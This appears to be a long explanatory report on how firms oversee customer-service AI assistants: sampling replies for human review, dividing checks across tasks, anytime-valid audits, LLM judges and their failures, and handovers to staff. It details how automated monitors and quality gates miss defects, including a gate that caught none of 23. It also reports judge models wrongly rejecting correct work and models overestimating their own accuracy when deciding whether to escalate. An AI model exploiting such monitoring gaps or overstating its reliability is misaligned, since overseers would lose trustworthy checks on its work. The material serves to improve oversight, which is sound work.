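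Even a useful confidence score misses mistakes the model makes confidently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which answers to financial questions people should review. When people could review 20% of the answers, methods based on the model's output caught between 7% and 25% of its confident mistakes, while random selection would have caught about 20%. Methods based on the model's internal activity caught 26% to 40%, but they require access to that activity. The random sample of unflagged items is therefore also a way to find confident mistakes.

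Some newer systems try a stronger model before they ask a person. *HyPAC* (2026) uses two confidence thresholds to divide items among a cheap model, a model that reasons at length before answering, and people. It looks for the thresholds that minimize the cost of labelling while keeping the total error below a chosen limit with high probability. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a similar system for labelling in e-commerce, which sends people the items that neither kind of model is likely to get right. A firm can then use the human labels to improve its prompts and rules. The study treats those labels as correct but notes that people may be inconsistent when a rule is subjective.

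### What a review is worth

The chance of error is only part of what makes an item worth reviewing. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can do anything about the error, how much harm it would cause and what the review costs. In its simplest form, the rule is to review an output when

chance of error × chance the reviewer fixes it × cost of the error > cost of the review.

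Suppose a review takes a few minutes of staff time and costs £1.50. The firm's assistant gives three kinds of reply.

| Subject of the reply | Chance of error | Chance the reviewer fixes it | Cost of an error | Expected saving from a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a late return is allowed | 4% | 80% | £60 | £1.92 |
| Opening hours | 15% | 90% | £5 | £0.68 |
| Whether a part fits an old appliance | 30% | 10% | £40 | £1.20 |

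Only the replies about late returns are worth reviewing, although they are the least likely to be wrong. Mistakes about opening hours are common but cost the firm little. Replies about old appliances are often wrong, but the reviewer usually has no better information than the assistant, so the firm would do better to buy a parts list. If staff don't have time for every worthwhile review, they should start with those that save the most per minute of reviewing.

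The rule also gives a confidence threshold for each kind of reply. Reviewing a late-return reply pays for itself when the chance of error exceeds 1.50 / (0.80 × 60), or about 3%. For a reply about opening hours, the chance must exceed 33%. A single threshold of 90% confidence would wrongly release late-return replies with a 9% chance of error and wrongly hold back opening-hours replies with a 15% chance.

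The inputs are uncertain, and changes in them could reverse the decision. Reviewing late-return replies saves money only if a mistake costs more than about £47. Even then, it could lose money if reviewers turn too many correct replies into wrong ones. If they do this to 1% of correct replies, and each new error costs £60, the expected saving falls by £0.58, to £1.34. The firm therefore needs to measure how often its reviewers miss errors and how often they introduce them.

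There is still little evidence that the fuller rule beats ranking by risk alone. In a test on public data, *Risk Is Not Review Value* found the two rankings almost tied on one measure of exposure to wrong answers when reviewers could check 20% of outputs. The fuller rule did better on a second measure, but that result depended on the test's assumptions about which types of error reviewers could act on.

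### Dividing checks among several tasks

A firm may also need to measure many things at once, such as the share of billing complaints in each region and the quality of service in each team. Ye and colleagues study how to divide a fixed number of human labels among such tasks. If the firm knew how hard each task was, the best allocation would be

checks for a task ∝ √(importance × remaining uncertainty / cost per check).

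The remaining uncertainty is the variance left in the human labels after the firm has made the best use of the model's labels in a prediction-powered estimate. It was about 0.084 for the billing complaints discussed earlier. Ye and colleagues found values from 0.024 to 0.239 across 68 survey questions.

For example, a team might have 500 checks to divide between two equally important tasks at those extremes, with equal costs. The square roots are 0.155 and 0.489, so the easier task gets 0.155 / (0.155 + 0.489), or 24%, which is about 120 checks. The harder task gets the other 380.

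The square root comes from diminishing returns. With n checks, the variance of a task's estimate is the remaining uncertainty divided by n, so one more check reduces the variance by roughly that uncertainty divided by n². If each task has 250 checks, the next check is ten times as useful on the harder task. With 120 checks on the easier task and 380 on the harder one, the next check is equally useful on either, so moving checks between them would gain nothing. This split gives the same combined precision as about 635 checks divided evenly. Splitting the 500 checks in direct proportion to difficulty, with 46 on the easier task and 454 on the harder one, would be no better than an even split because the easier task would get too few.

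A task that is four times as important gets twice as many checks, and one whose checks cost four times as much gets half as many.

In practice, the firm does not know the remaining uncertainty until people have labelled some items. Ye and colleagues' method starts with a few labels for each task, three in their experiments, and estimates the uncertainty from them. It then gives the next label to the task with the highest value of

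importance × (estimated uncertainty + allowance) / (cost × n²),

and updates the estimate for that task after each label. The allowance is large when a task has few labels and shrinks as they accumulate. Without it, a task whose first three labels happened to agree would look easy and might get hardly any more. A firm that collects labels in daily batches can update the figures once a day.

In a simulation with 100 tasks, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels than an even split to reach the same precision. On real data from the 68 survey questions, it needed at most 4.5% fewer. Over 2,000 people had answered these questions, and GPT-4.1-mini had predicted each person's answers.

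The gap implies that the benefit depends on how much the tasks differ. With 2,000 labels, the expected error of an even split was 36% above that of the ideal allocation in the simulation, but only about 10% above it in the survey. When the researchers made the survey questions vary more in importance, cost and difficulty together, the method's error was up to 40% lower than with an even split. A firm whose tasks are similar to one another loses little by dividing its checks evenly. If it already knows that some tasks matter far more than others, it can give those tasks more checks without using an algorithm to learn their difficulty.

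The method can also be less accurate than an even split when labels are scarce, as it was in the survey with fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question. This was mainly because the early answers to some yes-or-no questions leaned one way by chance. Those questions looked easy, so the method gave them few further labels while its estimates were still inaccurate.

A firm with past data can avoid some of this learning. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, use earlier surveys answered by both people and a model to predict a new question's remaining uncertainty from its wording. Their approach reduced mean squared error by 11.4% in one survey and 10.5% in another, compared with using only human answers spread evenly across questions. Most of the improvement came from moving human answers between questions, and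 a smaller part came from using the model's predictions in the estimates.

They also warn against using the model's raw accuracy to decide where checks should go. A model that scores every chat one point too high is never right, but a few checks reveal the error and the firm can subtract it. A model that predicts "satisfied" for every customer may be highly accurate, but its labels don't reduce the number of checks needed.

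The same logic applies to choosing items within a task. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, check items more often when the human label is hard to predict from the information available, including the models' outputs. In a simulation, this needed about 10% fewer human labels than checking every item with equal probability. Checking items more often when the models disagreed did much worse than equal probability, presumably because the simulated models often agreed on items whose human labels were hard to predict. Real models may behave differently, since they tend to disagree more on texts that people disagree about. Still, a signal that helps staff find mistakes may not help a firm measure them.

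### Stopping an audit early

Suppose a firm will launch an assistant only if its error rate is below 5%. Staff check 100 replies a day, and the manager plans to stop on the first day that the whole 95% confidence interval is below 5%. Stopping early saves work, but it invalidates the interval. An ordinary interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate when the firm fixes the sample size in advance and looks once. Here, the manager looks every day and stops as soon as a lucky run of replies brings the interval below 5%. Over ten equally spaced looks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 19%, and it keeps rising with further looks.

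Anytime-valid methods replace the single interval with a sequence of wider ones. There is a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true rate, so the firm can check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

Gao and colleagues build their sequence from a betting game. For each possible value of the true rate, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets against that value before seeing each new human label, at odds that would be fair if the value were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The interval therefore excludes only the values whose gamblers have reached £20.

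Ao and colleagues use a simpler formula from earlier work. For a random sample of n checks, the interval extends either side of the observed rate by

(1.7 / n) × √(v × (ln ln 2v + 0.72 × ln(5.2 / α))),

where v is n / 4 and α is 0.025 for a 95% interval. With 400 checks, that is 10 percentage points. An ordinary interval would extend by at most 4.9.

More efficient anytime-valid methods need fewer human labels, but still more than a random sample whose size is fixed in advance. Gao and colleagues estimated how often a DeepSeek model agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. The true figure was about 62%. Their method needed about 870 human labels to estimate it to within five percentage points, compared with 1,100 for the next best anytime-valid method. A fixed-size random sample would need only about 360. A firm that can set the number of checks beforehand and wait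 for all of them should usually do that.

Anytime-valid methods are most useful when the answer may be obvious early. If 30 of the first 100 replies are wrong, the simple formula gives an interval from 11% to 49%, and the firm can reject the assistant that day. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a two-sided rule of this kind for repeated answers to a single prompt, and stops sampling when the whole interval is either below or above the chosen error limit.

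Ao and colleagues apply the idea to choosing among several versions of a service. An LLM judge scores every case at a cost of perhaps $0.01, and people check some of the cases at perhaps $0.20 each. The human checks are needed because the judge's scores may be biased towards one version's style, and collecting more of them would not reveal the bias. At each step, the method tests the current leader and its closest rival, and sends people more of the cases where the judge has been least reliable. It stops when the lower end of the leader's interval is above the upper end of every other version's. On a customer support task, it chose the best version in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human checks by about 90%. The guarantee still holds if the human checks come back late, although the decision takes longer.

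These guarantees have conditions. Gao and colleagues assume that human labels contain no errors and that the mix of items stays the same throughout the audit. A product recall halfway through would change that mix. Nobody has yet proved that the usual confidence intervals are valid for Ye and colleagues' method of dividing checks among tasks. In the survey, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 92.4% to 94.8% of the time, which is close enough for most internal reports.

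## Can a second model do the checking in customer service?

Even with well-chosen samples, staff read only a small part of what a busy chat assistant writes, while a second model can read all of it. Some firms have an LLM judge score every conversation. Some also run a quality gate, an automatic check that decides whether to release a reply or a new version of the assistant. Judges can match or beat people on narrow questions when given the right documents. But a judge can miss most of the bad conversations or reject most of the good ones, and the usual measures of agreement with people can hide both failures.

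### What goes in and what comes out

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, defines a basic LLM judge as a function that takes an item and some supplied context and returns a verdict. A judge that isn't given the returns policy, for example, has no basis for a verdict that 40 days is too long for a return. The survey also covers newer judges that look for more evidence themselves.

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample prompt for a model that judges customer-support conversations at Dialpad, a business communications company. The judge receives the assistant's instructions and policy, the customer's goal, the list of available tools, the full transcript and the results of a rule-based check on which tools the assistant used. It judges whether the assistant completed the task and gives scores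 from 1 to 5 on criteria such as following the procedure, respecting restrictions and communicating clearly. It also flags any action that the assistant claimed but never performed, and explains its scores in two to four sentences that cite specific turns. A fixed rule then converts the scores into a pass or a fail, requiring, for example, at least 4 for following the procedure.

An assistant's pass rate depends heavily on which judge is used. Laskar and colleagues gave five judges the same rubric and tested 17 assistants on 500 simulated support scenarios. All five judges ranked GPT-5.4 first, but its pass rate was 33.8% with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 58.6% with Gemma 4 31B. There were no human labels to show which figure was more accurate. A firm can therefore trust a judge's ranking of assistants more than the pass rates it gives them.

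The bank Nubank uses judges in this way to choose between versions of its assistants. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how three analysts labelled conversations and explained their labels. Software then rewrote the judges' prompts to fit the analysts' majority labels and reasons. On four criteria, the finished judges were right 73% to 89% of the time. The 89% comes from a test set of only about 27 items. On the same items, a short handwritten prompt scored 69%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 78%.

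In live tests of the bank's card-delivery assistant, customers were more satisfied with the versions in which the judges found fewer failures. This supports using judges to choose a version, although the tests covered only 11 versions and the later ones also had better tools. The tests do not show how many bad conversations the judges miss once the chosen version is in use.

### Agreement with people and missed defects

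Suppose that 50 of 1,000 conversations contain a defect, such as a wrong statement about refunds. A judge catches 10 of them, misses 40 and wrongly flags 10 good conversations. It agrees with the human labels on 95% of conversations, but its sensitivity is only 20%. Kappa would be low, at 0.26, but would not show whether the judge's errors were mainly missed defects or false alarms.

A high correlation with human scores can also mislead. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 36 of 54 judge models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but warns that this alone does not guarantee human-like judgement. A judge that scores every reply one point too high correlates perfectly with human scores, yet it passes every reply that people would fail by a point or less.

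Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, recommend a different measure for judges at Meta, where they work:

net detection rate = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose flags are unrelated to the defects scores 0. The judge in the example scores 0.19. Meta's judges had been in production for over a year, and the measures for each component looked acceptable. When auditors first compared the overall verdicts with independently reviewed labels from live traffic, the net detection rate for failures of the model itself was −0.022, no better than chance. Luo and Gao say that the human reviewers working with the judges had been compensating for the judges' poor performance.

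### A gate that did not read the judge's scores

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An LLM judge marked each test conversation as a pass or fail on three criteria: understanding what the customer wanted, using the brand's voice and personalising the service. It could also note a suspected bug. A separate quality gate passed or failed the conversation as a whole.

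The researchers compared the gate with a human review of the transcripts. In one batch, people found 9 recurring problems and the gate caught 2 of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught none.

The judge's notes explain much of this. The judge wrote a bug note on 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described a problem with confirming the order or with the contents of the cart. It filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because the rubric had no suitable category. In one case, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the cart and then asked to confirm the order anyway, and the judge filed that under "brand voice" as well.

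None of the 125 notes caused a conversation to fail, because the gate did not use the judge's notes or scores. It failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the assistant had not replied.

The 0 out of 23 result is therefore evidence about the wiring, since the gate would have passed those conversations even with a perfect judge. The 2 out of 9 result may be better evidence about the judge. The numbering of the conversations suggests that the first batch was part of the second. Since the gate flagged nothing in the second batch, the two catches probably came from a separate log of the judge's low scores.

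The notes do not prove that the judge was good at finding defects, either. Zhang and colleagues sorted them by keyword and did not check each one against a human label. In a separate test, two people labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output and together found defects in 16, or 20%. The judge wrote bug notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. If the 80 are typical, most of those notes were on conversations where neither person would have found a defect, and a gate that acted on every note would have blocked many good conversations.

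The findings about the rubric are firmer. Across all the batches, people identified 30 recurring problems. The rubric had no category for half of them, such as losing track of the order or ignoring an allergy, so even a better model would have had nowhere to record them.

The exact rates are much less certain. The 22% is based on only 9 problems, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 55%. A single analyst identified the 23 defects. The study covers one assistant for one brand, and a program generated the conversations, with more difficult scenarios than real customers would bring. All three authors work at the company Lumivate and had access to the system's code and logs, so the study is closer to an internal review than an outside audit.

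### Correcting the flagged rate

If a firm knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate how many conversations are really defective. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of items that a model flags gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

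A defective conversation is the positive case here. Suppose that the judge flags 2% of conversations and its sensitivity is 0.22.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9.1% |
| 0.99 | 4.8% |
| 0.98 | 0% |

If a judge flags 2% of conversations and finds 22% of the defects, the true defect rate depends on the judge's specificity. With perfect specificity, every flag is correct and the true rate is 0.02 / 0.22, or about 9%. With a specificity of 98%, false alarms alone would account for all the flags, and the true rate would be zero. Measuring specificity precisely enough to tell a serious problem from none takes many labels. If a judge raises no false alarms on 300 good conversations, the firm can conclude only that the judge's specificity is probably at least 99%.

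The sensitivity is uncertain too. If 0.22 comes from 2 catches out of 9, the true value could plausibly be from 0.06 to 0.55. Even with perfect specificity, the estimated defect rate would then range from about 4% to 32%. Zhang and colleagues present their own corrected rates only as illustrations, because they did not measure specificity and they calculated sensitivity from recurring problems instead of individual turns.

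The formula divides by the net detection rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this rate is small. At 0.21, a one-point error in the flagged rate changes the answer by almost five points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method also requires a judge that does better than random guessing. That requirement would have ruled out Meta's judges at their first audit.

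The firm estimates both error rates from a calibration set of conversations that people have labelled, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes. Prediction-powered inference needs human labels from a random sample of the conversations the firm wants to measure. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the firm can reuse one calibration set across several months or assistants, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same. They could change if a new product leads to unfamiliar complaints.

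The formula cannot correct a flagged rate of zero. With perfect specificity, it gives zero for any sensitivity above zero. With lower specificity, it gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero, which is a possible defect rate but not an informative estimate. A gate that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the formula becomes 0 / 0. Zero flags could mean that there are no defects or that the gate cannot detect them, and someone has to read the conversations to find out which.

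### Where judges match people

Model judges tend to do well when the question is narrow and they are given the evidence. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge given notes on what a correct conversation should achieve agreed with a human rater at a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92, although the study counted ambiguous cases as agreement. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a GPT-4o judge with ordinary human annotators on 522 summaries of support cases. Both answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the summary covered the customer's issue. The judge matched an expert's labels better than the annotators did on almost every metric.

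Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, had three model judges decide whether a video supported a claim that cited it. This task is similar to checking a reply against a policy document. The judges agreed with two human annotators 80% to 95% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash flagged all 46 claims that one annotator had identified as unsupported.

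That last result offers limited reassurance, because Gemini 3 Flash had already flagged about half the test claims and had accepted only 50. Finding no errors among 50 claims is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The judges accepted at least 81% of the almost 12,000 claims in the full set, so hundreds of errors could remain undetected.

Results on broader questions vary by criterion. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with three trained human raters on 242 conversations between customers and voice assistants. The table gives average scores on four criteria, where higher is better. The human scores come from the rater the study used as its baseline.

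| Criterion | Telecom: person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Retail: person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task in few turns | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Asks for confirmation when needed | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Gets consent before irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Reaches the goal after mishearing the customer | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

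The judges' scores were close to the person's on the first two criteria. On consent before irreversible actions, such as cancelling a plan, the judges' scores were far from the person's in telecom. All three human raters gave high scores there, so one unusual rater does not explain the gap.

Under Singh and colleagues' definitions, a higher score means that the assistant obtained consent more often, so the judges reported more violations than people did. Singh and colleagues nevertheless interpret the gap as people being stricter about safety and the judges overlooking risks. One of the paper's examples is consistent with the judges being stricter. When a customer's SIM card is locked, the safe step is to transfer the customer to a member of staff, but the judges sometimes penalised the assistant for not finishing the job itself. However, the judges scored recovery from misheard words more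 generously than people did, so a firm that relied on them would overestimate how many of these customers got what they needed.

Across ten criteria, the correlation between human and judge scores in retail was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5. In telecom it was only 0.30 and 0.59. Even the retail figures depend heavily on one criterion, the number of turns needed to recover from an error, which has much larger values than the others. Without it, the retail correlations fall to about 0.70 and 0.76. The study also compared only average scores, and a judge can match a person's average while disagreeing about which conversations were good.

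Luo and Gao found similar variation at Meta. In the final audit they report, the judges had a net detection rate of 0.69 for spotting when a business had not supplied the information a customer needed, compared with 0.55 for people working with the judges. For failures of the model itself, the judges scored 0.55 and people working with them scored 0.61. The judge alone was right 76% of the time about whether one assistant had completed its task, compared with 68% for people alone and 82% for the two together. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

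### Judges that reject good work

A model that judges another model's work can catch every error and still be nearly useless. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how five models judge another model's work when it comes with an account of how the work was done. In one of their 19 tasks, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service at a low price. The judge sees the candidate restaurants, some customer reviews and a recommendation that either meets all the requirements or breaks exactly one. Some recommendations come with a list of steps in which the assistant claims to have checked each requirement, and others come alone.

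The judges rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations with or without a confident account, but the accounts made some judges reject more of the correct ones too. Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate account. Its sensitivity was then 1 and its specificity 0.04, for a net detection rate of 0.04. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and those increases could be due to chance.

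In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the judges gave as a reason that the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, which suggests one cause. When the researchers added the names, Qwen3-Next-80B's rate with the most elaborate account fell from 96% to 65%, but the rate still rose with the amount of detail, from 25% with no account. In many of the remaining rejections, the judges treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it.

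The judge's confidence scores would not have helped a firm find these mistakes. Qwen3-Next-80B reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

Half the recommendations in the experiment were wrong, which makes strict judges look better than they would in most customer service. Across the five models, detailed accounts raised wrongful rejections from 39% to 60% and reduced misses from 1.4% to zero. If the same rates applied to 1,000 replies of which 50 were wrong, judges given detailed accounts would reject about 200 more correct replies and catch less than one more error. Staff would then have to review those 200 replies, which is work the judge was supposed to save them.

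The tasks were about restaurants, and the review that exposed each error was always visible, so an elaborate account might still help conceal an error that is harder to find. A firm can easily test its own judge by showing it the same correct replies with and without the assistant's account of its work. If the judge rejects more replies when the account is included, the firm can remove or shorten the account.

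### Setting up a judge and measuring what it misses

A firm should first have people read whole transcripts and list what goes wrong, then write the rubric from that list. The coffee brand's rubric shows what can happen when this step is skipped. Each category needs a definition and a consequence, so that a serious failure reaches the gate. Zhang and colleagues propose this change but have not tested it. They expect new categories to fix how problems are filed, but to help less with detecting problems that develop over several turns, because the judge may need to see how the cart changed.

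Where possible, the firm should check facts against its own systems and leave the rest to the judge. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and AI agents working together, follows this rule. The firm can check the order database to see whether the assistant placed an order, and the log to see whether the customer confirmed it first. These checks are necessary but not enough, because an assistant can call the right tools and still mishandle the customer. In Laskar and colleagues' test, one small model passed the rule-based checks in 86.8% of scenarios, but the five judges passed it in only 10.8% on average.

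The next step is to build a calibration set. *HAS-Bench* describes a plan in which two people separately label each item with the judge's rubric and a third settles their disagreements. For each category that matters, the set should include enough defective conversations to measure sensitivity and enough good ones to measure specificity. A judge that is reliable on missing information may be poor on consent, and a single overall figure would hide the difference.

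Once the judge is in use, staff must keep checking a random sample of the conversations it passed, as with any unflagged replies. The sample also gives an up-to-date estimate of the judge's sensitivity. Suppose the judge flags 200 of 10,000 conversations in a month. Staff confirm 150 of the flags and find defects in 21 of a random 300 conversations that passed, which implies about 686 missed defects. The judge therefore caught 150 of roughly 836 defective conversations, a sensitivity of 18%, with a 95% range of about 13% to 27%.

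At Meta, the first reviewer labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's verdict. When the two disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasons, then decides. Depending on the cause of the disagreement, the firm corrects the label, the guidelines or the judge. Over four audits, the judges' net detection rate for model failures rose from −0.022 to 0.22, then 0.33, then 0.55. Luo and Gao cannot say which change caused the rise, because the guidelines, the judges and the reviewers' training all changed over the same period.

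In a continuous series for one assistant, the judge's score for spotting missing business information also later lost about two-fifths of its gain. Then the human reviewers' labels began to match the auditors' labels completely. Luo and Gao treat this as a breakdown in the measurement, not as a sign that the reviewers had become perfect. They advise measuring again whenever the product, customers, guidelines, prompt or underlying model changes.

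## When should a live conversation pass to a person, and does the handover work?

A judge that flags a bad conversation after it ends can help a firm improve its assistant, but it is too late to help that customer. For that, the firm has to notice the problem during the conversation and escalate it to someone who can fix it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied such takeovers in a large experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Staff generally rescued conversations when the model couldn't solve a problem, but did much worse once the customer was frustrated.

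### What should trigger a transfer?

The simplest trigger is a customer asking for a person. In a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers, 87% said being able to reach one was essential, although half also said that AI made service easier (Davison, 2026, *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*). California will soon require this option by law, with a 15-minute limit for reaching a person or arranging a call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

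Other triggers depend on the firm detecting a reason to transfer the customer. One is a request outside the model's competence. Gupta and colleagues describe assistants at Nubank that transfer a customer when no written procedure covers the situation, when they cannot retrieve the necessary data or when their confidence is low. Another is a sign that the customer is losing patience. Fin, a customer service agent made by the software company Intercom, transfers customers who show strong anger or keep repeating themselves. A third is a topic where mistakes do serious harm, such as fraud. A member of staff who is watching the conversation may also step in before any automatic trigger does.

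A single message is often weak evidence that a conversation should pass to a person. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system that tracks requests for a person and attempts at clarification across several turns. The wording of a message can trigger a proposed transfer, but the system applies fixed rules to this record to decide whether the transfer happens.

The firm can also ask the customer whether they want a person. Yarullin (2025), in *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question*, explains that Fin chooses between transferring the customer, offering a transfer and carrying on. Businesses can add their own rules, such as an immediate transfer for anyone angry about billing, and such rules apply to three-quarters of Fin's traffic. An offer suits doubtful cases because a customer who is happy with the assistant can decline.

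### Needless and late transfers

Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers need a person. The system transfers 150 customers, 80 of whom need one. Its precision, the share of transfers that were necessary, is 53%. Its recall, the share of customers needing a person who were transferred, is 80%. Staff spend time on 70 customers whom the assistant could have served, while 20 who need a person don't reach one. Making the trigger more sensitive would help some of those 20 but give staff more unnecessary transfers.

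As with judges, overall accuracy hides these errors, since never transferring anyone would have been right for 90% of customers. Yarullin reports that Intercom's model makes the right escalation decision in over 98% of the cases it handles, which are nine-tenths of the total. That figure doesn't show how many customers who needed a person failed to reach one. Such failures can put customers off chatbots. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 27% of customers in the same Gartner survey said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

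Ordinary precision and recall also ignore timing. If the right moment to transfer is a customer's sixth message, a transfer at the fifth counts as a complete mistake. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Time to Transfer*, proposed giving partial credit instead:

score = exp(−d² / 2T²),

where d is the distance in messages from the right moment and T is a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 2, a transfer one message early or late scores 0.88. An extra setting can penalise lateness more heavily. At one value of that setting, a transfer one message early scores 0.92 and one message late scores 0.78. A firm that is short of staff can penalise early transfers more instead. In either case, people have to label the right moment, and they may disagree about it.

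### Setting the threshold

The threshold for a transfer depends on costs, like the threshold for reviewing a reply. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that a model with accurate confidence should answer only if its chance of being right is at least

1 − cost of a transfer / cost of a wrong answer.

If a transfer costs £4 of staff time and a wrong answer costs £16, the threshold is 75%.

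When models decide for themselves whether to pass a decision to a person, their thresholds differ widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to make decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, then to act on the decision or escalate it to a person. The prompts included the accuracy of a simple prediction rule. GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time when the rule was 53% accurate, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated about half the time when it was 91% accurate. In two-thirds of comparisons, the models overestimated their own accuracy.

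Telling GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. The test did not use customer conversations, and newer models may do better, but a firm should still measure its own assistant's threshold for escalating before launch.

The formula includes only the labour cost of a transfer. It assumes that the person who takes over will get the answer right and that the customer will be no worse off for having started with the model. The Alibaba experiment tested how far these assumptions hold.

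### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba ran the experiment on its shopping site Taobao from 15 to 31 August 2024. It randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise a model and 345 to carry on as before. Wang and colleagues had data on 680,676 chats from these 647 workers, including some from the two weeks before the change, so they could compare how each group's results changed.

The model handled only standard requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats. One algorithm monitored these chats for signs of frustration and another for requests that the model couldn't handle. Either could hand the chat to the supervising worker, who could also step in unprompted. The same workers handled all other chats themselves.

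| Chats | Duration | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the model | −16.8% | +2.3 percentage points (not significant) | −0.412 |
| Not eligible | −1.8% | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.091 |
| All | −3.2% | +0.3 points (not significant) | +0.055 (not significant) |

In eligible chats, the model saved time but customers liked the service less. It is less certain whether the model solved their problems as often. The 95% range for the change in repeat contacts runs from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2. When Wang and colleagues re-analysed the data by hour instead of by day, they estimated a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The results are therefore compatible with a modest increase in unsolved problems. The ratings are also limited, because customers rated only 17% of chats.

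### What happened after each kind of takeover

To compare types of escalation, Wang and colleagues paired each of 11,069 supervised chats with a similar chat that a worker in the control group handled alone. The table shows the differences between them.

| Type of escalation | Share of supervised chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: request beyond the model | 44.1% | +19.1% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
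| Emotional: customer frustrated or doubtful | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Started by the supervisor | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (not significant at 5%) | −0.524 |
| None | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |

Wang and colleagues took their percentage changes in duration directly from the coefficients of a model of log duration, an approximation that works well for small changes but not for large ones. Converted exactly, the 64.6% fall is about 48% and the 40.8% rise is about 50%.

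Customers whose chats were escalated for technical reasons were about as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout, although their chats took longer. Customers whose chats were escalated for emotional reasons gave much lower ratings and were more likely to come back with the same problem. When supervisors chose to take over, ratings fell between those for the two types of escalation. They were 0.4 points higher than ratings after emotional escalations, but this difference could be due to chance because its margin of error is about 0.5 points.

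Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by timing and effort. Technical escalations and supervisors' own takeovers tended to come early, when customers were only moderately annoyed. Emotional escalations tended to come later, after frustration had built up. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after emotional escalations, compared with 10.0 after technical ones. They took the initiative, for instance by following up unprompted, in 44% of chats after emotional escalations and 58% after technical ones. Their messages showed about as much empathy in both cases. Wang and colleagues liken the reduced effort to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe nothing they do will make a difference.

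That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary when workers took over, so it cannot show that earlier takeovers would have helped the angry customers. One message fewer is also a small difference, and a worker who joins late may have less left to ask. Pay may have contributed, because Alibaba paid for eligible chats by volume, while pay for other chats also depended on quality. Workers therefore had little financial reason to spend longer on a difficult chat.

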